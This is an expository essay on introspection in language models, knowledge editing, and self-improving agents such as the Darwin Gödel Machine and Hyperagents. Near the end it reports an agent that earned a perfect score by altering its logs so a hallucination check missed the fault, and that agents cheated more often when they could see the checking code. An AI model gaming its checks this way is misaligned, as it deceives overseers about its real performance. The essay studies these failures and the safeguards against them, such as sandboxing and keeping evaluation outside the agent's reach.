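The experiments suggest that models have real but narrow access to their own activations. They can detect a disturbance, sometimes locate it, and occasionally identify its kind, but they mostly guess at its content. Hampton thought a monkey might similarly detect that a memory is present without learning anything about what it contains.

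### What counts as introspection

Whether this narrow access counts as introspection depends on the definition. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require a report to be accurate and causally linked to the state it describes. They consider a model to be introspecting in a minimal sense when it correctly infers its own temperature, the setting that determines how random its choice of words is, but not when it describes how it came to write a poem.

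If the model infers its temperature from how erratic its own text is, anyone else could do the same. Siyuan Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access: a process is introspective only if it yields more reliable information about the system's internal states than any process that takes as little computation and is available to an outsider without special knowledge of the situation. Lindsey prefers this definition because he also excludes conclusions that a model could draw from its own output.

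The difference matters for several experiments that seemed to show introspection. In one, a model learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had calculated from its activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only a basic encoding of the input words did just as well. An outsider could therefore predict the labels without access to the model's later processing.

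Concept injection does better by this standard, because the prompt is always the same and someone who reads only the prompt can do no better than chance. Comparing the model with an engineer who has a probe is harder. Rubin's probe used little compute and was more accurate than the model, but it needed access to the activations and 288 labelled examples. Whether the model's access is privileged depends on whether those requirements count as "special knowledge", which is unclear.

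*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to how they would respond in a given situation. Singh and colleagues think that even this access is not enough to show that a model represents anything about how it works, because it could predict its response by producing it internally and reading off the result. They also imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceed a certain size. The report would be accurate and have the right cause, even though the program would only be checking its activations against a threshold.

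They suggest several kinds of evidence that a signal represents the model's own processing. The signal should respond to various relevant disturbances, not just to a side effect such as unusually large activations. The model should also use it for other purposes, such as lowering its confidence. The monkeys' memory signal met a similar standard, since it served several purposes. Among language model studies, Lindsey's experiment with forced replies comes closest to meeting it, because the model used information about its earlier activations to deny that it had intended a word.

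### From detecting a state to meta-self-awareness

Meta-self-awareness, in Morin's sense, is being aware that one is self-aware. It requires a model to represent its state as a mental state, which is Lindsey's fourth criterion. There is only indirect evidence that models do this. The gates in Gemma could meet the criterion if they represented "an unusual thought", but they could also be an elaborate version of the threshold.

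To report its own internal state, a model would have to attribute the state to itself as well as detect it. Lederman and Mahowald injected thoughts into Qwen and Llama while asking whether another model had received one. At many layers, the models said "yes" about as often as when asked about themselves. At other layers they said "yes" less often about the other model, which Lederman and Mahowald at first took as a sign of direct access. They lost confidence in that reading when they found that Qwen also said "yes" less often about itself if the prompt was as long as the one about the other model. The "yes" answers may therefore carry little information about whose state has changed.

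Engineers usually use "meta-self-awareness" to mean that a system knows how its own awareness works. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept by altering a model's activations, but told the model that they had retrained its weights on the concept. The model detected the injections about as well as when they told it the truth, which suggests that it could not tell what they had changed. The reasons that models invented for saying "bread" also suggest that they don't know how they produce their own reports.

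The remaining sense requires a system to change its own awareness. Training and added documents improved detection, but researchers made those changes, not the models. A model that represents the concept of an aquarium in its activations on request changes what it represents, which is different from changing how it monitors itself.

Models trained to detect injected states became much better at it but did not gain control over those states. Rivera and Africa used injections to push five of their trained models, and the untrained versions, towards wrong answers to factual questions. Each trained model gave the intended wrong answer more often than its untrained version, by 4 to 25 percentage points. This is partly because strong injections often made the untrained models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent. But if detecting an injection had helped a model discount it, the trained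 models should have resisted better.

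## Agents that revise what they know and how they learn

A language model can sometimes detect a change to its own activations without being able to do anything about it. An agent built around a model can do more, because its harness (the code around the model) can store notes, alter the model's weights or rewrite parts of itself.

Suppose a travel assistant learned in training that the ferry to an island leaves from Pier 3. The ferry company has since moved it to Pier 7, and a passenger who went to the wrong pier complains. The assistant could correct the pier number. It could also revise its record of which facts to trust, for example by noting that pier numbers from before the harbour was rebuilt are probably out of date. Or it could change how it learns, by reading the company's notices every morning instead of waiting for complaints.

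If the assistant knows 100 facts about the harbour and 10 are out of date, correcting the one about the pier leaves nine errors. A note to distrust old pier numbers might apply to 12 of the other 99 facts, including seven of the errors. The assistant could then find most of the errors with 12 checks instead of 99. If it read the notices, it would also learn of changes that the company has not made yet.

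### Correcting a fact

The simplest correction uses external memory and leaves the model unchanged. The harness keeps a file of notes, searches it when a question arrives, and adds any relevant note to the prompt. The weights still favour Pier 3, but the prompt now contains "Pier 7". An engineer can inspect, date or delete the note. The correction fails if the search misses the note or the model doesn't use it.

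Other methods edit the weights. Some layers of a language model work roughly like a table of keys and values. A pattern in the input, such as words about the ferry, activates certain units, which then make certain words more likely. An edit changes the connections so that the same pattern makes "Pier 7" more likely. The harness no longer has to find a note, but the edit may also change answers about other ferries if words about them activate the same units. Unlike Doyle's truth maintenance system, neither method works out which other beliefs depended on the old pier, such as where to catch the connecting bus.

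Tests of editing usually check whether a model gives the new answer, still gives it when the question is reworded, and leaves unrelated answers alone. Fan, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Meta-Cognitive Knowledge Editing for Multimodal LLMs*, wanted to know whether an edited model also handles the scope and reliability of the edit. Their benchmark, CogEdit, has 1,174 questions about images and tests three abilities, which the ferry can illustrate:

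- **Conditions:** If the model learns that the ferry uses Pier 7 in storms, it should return to Pier 3 when there is no storm.
- **Boundaries:** It should not send passengers for a neighbouring island to Pier 7 as well.
- **Noise:** If the correction arrives mixed with distracting information, it should pick out the part that is right.

The table gives the percentage of right answers for LLaVA, a model with about 7 billion parameters.

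| Editing method | New answer under the condition | Old answer without the condition | New answer where the edit applies | Right answer outside its boundary | Right answer with two distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND, which edits weights | 85.4 | 47.4 | 94.9 | 44.8 | 5.0 |
| IKE, which puts the edit in the prompt | 78.4 | 31.9 | 76.5 | 28.3 | 34.7 |
| SERAC, which keeps edits in a separate memory | 98.8 | 52.0 | 99.7 | 53.2 | 53.4 |
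| MIND, the researchers' own method | 99.9 | 56.5 | 99.3 | 59.1 | 60.9 |

With SERAC, almost every edit succeeded, but the model then handled cases outside the edit's boundary correctly only about half the time. MIND did 4 to 7 points better on the three harder measures but still failed on about four questions in ten. LLaVA dates from 2023, and current models may do better.

Fan and colleagues describe MIND's parts in psychological terms. An adjustable "meta-memory" is supposed to provide self-awareness, a monitor estimates how much each of its units matters for a question, and a "label refiner" handles noise by reflection. In their tests, the refiner alone scored 58.7 on boundaries, almost as much as the whole system. On noise it scored only 36.1, while the meta-memory alone scored 54.5. The names are therefore a poor guide to what the parts do, since the refiner helps most with boundaries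 and the meta-memory does more against noise.

### Recording which facts to trust

A model can pass CogEdit without any record that someone has edited it. It might go back to answering "Pier 3" after the storm only because the question no longer contains the word "storm". To know that its pier numbers are unreliable, the assistant needs information such as where each number came from, how old it is, and how often similar facts have turned out to be wrong.

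External memory makes this fairly easy. If the assistant's notes show that 47 of 50 opening hours were correct but only 20 of 50 pier numbers were, it can look up only the pier numbers, as the third boiling-point agent double-checked only its dates.

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes SMART, which learns when a model can rely on its own knowledge and when it should use an outside tool. Another agent, MUSE, estimates how competent it is at an unfamiliar task and uses the estimate to choose a strategy.

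A record of reliability can go out of date too. Once the harbour is finished and the piers stop changing, looking up every pier wastes time. The assistant needs a way to decide how often to test its record and what to test it against. In most agents, the designers set that procedure and it stays the same.

### Who decides how the agent learns

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue that agents cannot keep improving for long under a fixed procedure. They divide metacognition about learning into three parts:

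- **Knowledge** covers the agent's abilities, the demands of its tasks and the merits of different ways to learn. The travel assistant might know that its pier numbers are often wrong and that complaints arrive late.
- **Planning** settles what to learn next and how. The assistant might decide to read the notices each morning and store any changes in memory.
- **Evaluation** examines whether the plan worked. After a month, the assistant might find that it gives fewer wrong directions but spends most of its time on notices about routes nobody asks about.

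Every self-improving agent has some form of metacognition. Liu and van der Schaar call it extrinsic if a loop fixed by people does it, and intrinsic if the agent does. They admit that this distinction is awkward, since people also program agents to reflect, so they base it on who makes the decisions that shape the learning while it is going on.

They give two reasons why a fixed loop eventually fails. First, the tasks may change. If the ferry company moves its notices to an app, the assistant will keep reading an empty web page every morning. Second, the agent may improve until the loop no longer suits it. A model that trains on its own answers, using only those it judges correct, gains less once it becomes better at solving problems than at checking solutions.

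Liu and van der Schaar compare three existing agents. STaR trains a model on its own written reasoning whenever that reasoning leads to the right answer, but people chose the tasks and the method. Voyager, which plays Minecraft, keeps track of its skills and chooses what to learn next. It did better than agents that followed a curriculum designed by experts, but it still learns every skill in the same way. Generative Agents, characters in a simulated town, reflect on their experiences and change their plans accordingly, for instance after noticing a new interest in research.

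These agents differ in their tasks and goals, so the comparison can't show that intrinsic metacognition caused the better results. Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that the hypothesis needs systematic testing. A fair test would compare two agents that differ only in whether they can revise the procedure they use to improve.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

The idea of a program that rewrites itself without limits predates language models. In *Goedel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that may change any part of itself, including the part that looks for changes, once it has proved that the change is beneficial. He called it "self-aware" in the sense that it can inspect and modify all its own behaviour. In practice, nobody can prove that a change such as adding a new search tool will make an agent better at its work.

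Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, made of a language model that never changes and some Python code that gives it tools and instructions. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few successors.
2. A second language model reads the logs of that agent's failures and proposes one improvement, following instructions that the researchers wrote.
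3. The agent makes the improvement in its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a programming test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test made from real software faults, compared with 20 per cent for the original. It had learned to edit single passages instead of whole files, and to make several attempts and choose the best.

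| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, a second programming test |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the best agent so far produces successors | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Letting improved agents make the later improvements added 11 points on SWE-bench, but a full run cost about 22,000 dollars, compared with about 10,000 for a run in which the original agent made every change. Some of the gain may have come from the extra computation.

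The agent can revise its tools and its way of working, but not the instructions for diagnosing failures. Self-revision works for programming because an agent that writes better code also becomes better at rewriting itself, whereas getting better at poetry wouldn't help it do so.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The meta agent's initial instructions are little more than a request to modify any part of the code.

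The researchers tested hyperagents on two tasks at once. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In robot training, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. The table gives median test scores from five runs of 100 rounds each.

| System | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
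| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the original meta agent throughout | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The version in the second row used the same language model, archive and tests as the full system and differed only in having a fixed meta agent, so comparing the two isolates the effect of an editable upper level. The full system did significantly better on both tasks.

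The difference in paper review looks larger than it is, because the original task agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format, and an agent that gets the format right can score about 0.5 by guessing. Hyperagents also did not beat the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine by a statistically significant margin, and in programming they did about as well as the original version. An editable improvement procedure therefore seems to replace an engineer's work in adapting a fixed procedure to each new task, but it has not yet clearly done better than the engineer.

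Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the meta agents had learned something general. They moved the agents to an unfamiliar task, marking solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, and did not let them change further. Each meta agent had 50 rounds to produce a better task agent.

| What the researchers carried over from the earlier tasks | Median improvement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
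| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

This is the best evidence that the upper level matters in its own right. The transferred meta agents could produce useful agents for marking mathematics, even though the transferred task agents were nearly useless for it. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gave no such benefit.

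The advantage of earlier experience is mainly speed. When the meta agents could keep changing over 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference. Progress also levelled off within a few hundred rounds, so the experiments do not show improvement that keeps accelerating.

### What the meta agents learned about their own learning

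Some meta agents wrote themselves a performance tracker. It stores the score of every version and subtracts the average of the previous five scores from the average of the latest five. A positive result means recent changes are helping. Other meta agents built a memory to store conclusions about what had worked.

One memory concerns a mistake in paper review. Version 55 predicted 63 per cent of the decisions correctly but rejected too many papers. Version 64 was better balanced, with an accuracy of 61 per cent. After another change, version 66 accepted 94 per cent of the papers, and its accuracy fell to 52 per cent. The meta agent recorded that it had over-corrected, attributed this to wording such as "critical yet fair", and wrote explicit grounds for rejection instead.

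In the ferry example, such an assistant would start checking every fact after one complaint, find that it now answers too slowly, and limit the checks to facts about piers. It would have learned something about how it learns, as well as about ferries.

The meta agent needs to know where its code is and how earlier versions performed. Like the smart cameras, it doesn't need a concept of self for this, and the tracker it uses for its own scores would also work on another program's.

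### Does the test score do all the work?

A sceptic could say that these agents resemble animals evolving under natural selection. Animals don't need to understand why a mutation helps for it to spread, because those without it leave fewer offspring. Similarly, the agents produce many changes and an outside test selects the good ones. Both systems did much worse without their archives, as this account predicts.

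Selection can't explain the whole result, because hyperagents with a frozen meta agent went through the same selection and improved much less. A test can only select among the changes the agents propose, so the quality of the proposals matters too.

A meta agent's proposals might also improve without self-knowledge, because it has become a better programmer or learned to check the format of its answers. Zhang and colleagues credit the tracker and the memory with much of the benefit, but they base this on reading the agents' code and notes. A direct test would be to delete the memory, or replace its contents with another run's results, and leave everything else unchanged. Researchers could also test for self-knowledge as they have with language models, by checking whether the meta agent predicts the effect of its latest change better than another model that has seen the same code and scores.

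The test can also select the wrong agents, because an agent with a high score may produce poor successors. A breakthrough may instead come from the successors of a mediocre agent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), therefore judges an agent's potential by the performance of all its descendants.

Hyperagents normally cannot change the test, the language model or the rule for choosing parents. In one experiment, they could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. They averaged 0.491 across the two tasks, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' own rule, but none of these differences was significant. In every run, they produced versions of the UCB method that some of the smart cameras used. Making one more level editable may have helped a little, but a well-designed fixed rule did at least as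 well, which is expected when the existing setting leaves little room for improvement.

### Revising on the basis of poor self-assessment

An agent that judges its own revisions can make itself worse. Suppose 30 of every 100 changes it proposes would help and 70 would do harm, and it judges each change correctly 60 per cent of the time. It will accept 18 helpful changes and 28 harmful ones. An outside test that is right 90 per cent of the time would let through 27 helpful changes and only 7 harmful ones. Self-assessment may therefore be too weak as the only check, even when it is better than chance.

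More reflection does not always help. Liu and colleagues' review cites evidence that reasoning models can strengthen their own errors and biases through flawed reflection. Liu and van der Schaar warn that an agent left entirely to itself may get stuck in unproductive learning or develop goals that conflict with what people want.

The damage from a wrong revision depends on what the agent revises. If the travel assistant stores a wrong pier, it sends passengers for one ferry to the wrong place. If it wrongly records that all its pier numbers are reliable, it stops looking any of them up. The worst case is a bad change to how it learns. For example, if the company's notice contradicts its memory, the assistant might conclude that the notices are unreliable and stop reading them. It would then keep the wrong pier and lose the source that could have corrected it.

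Outside tests have their own weakness, because an agent can raise its score without doing what the test was meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop a model from inventing the results of tools it had not used. One agent got a perfect score by changing its logs so that the check no longer detected the fault. Another agent scored lower but had made real progress. Agents cheated this way more often when they could see the checking code.

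For this reason, the researchers who built hyperagents kept the evaluation outside the part that the agents could edit and ran the agents' code in a closed environment. An archive of earlier versions also helps, because people can go back to one from before a bad change.

Liu and van der Schaar recommend that people and agents share control. People would set the goals and limits, and perhaps hand over more decisions as the agent proves reliable. The travel assistant might correct pier numbers on its own from the start, but ask a person before it stops reading the ferry company's notices.
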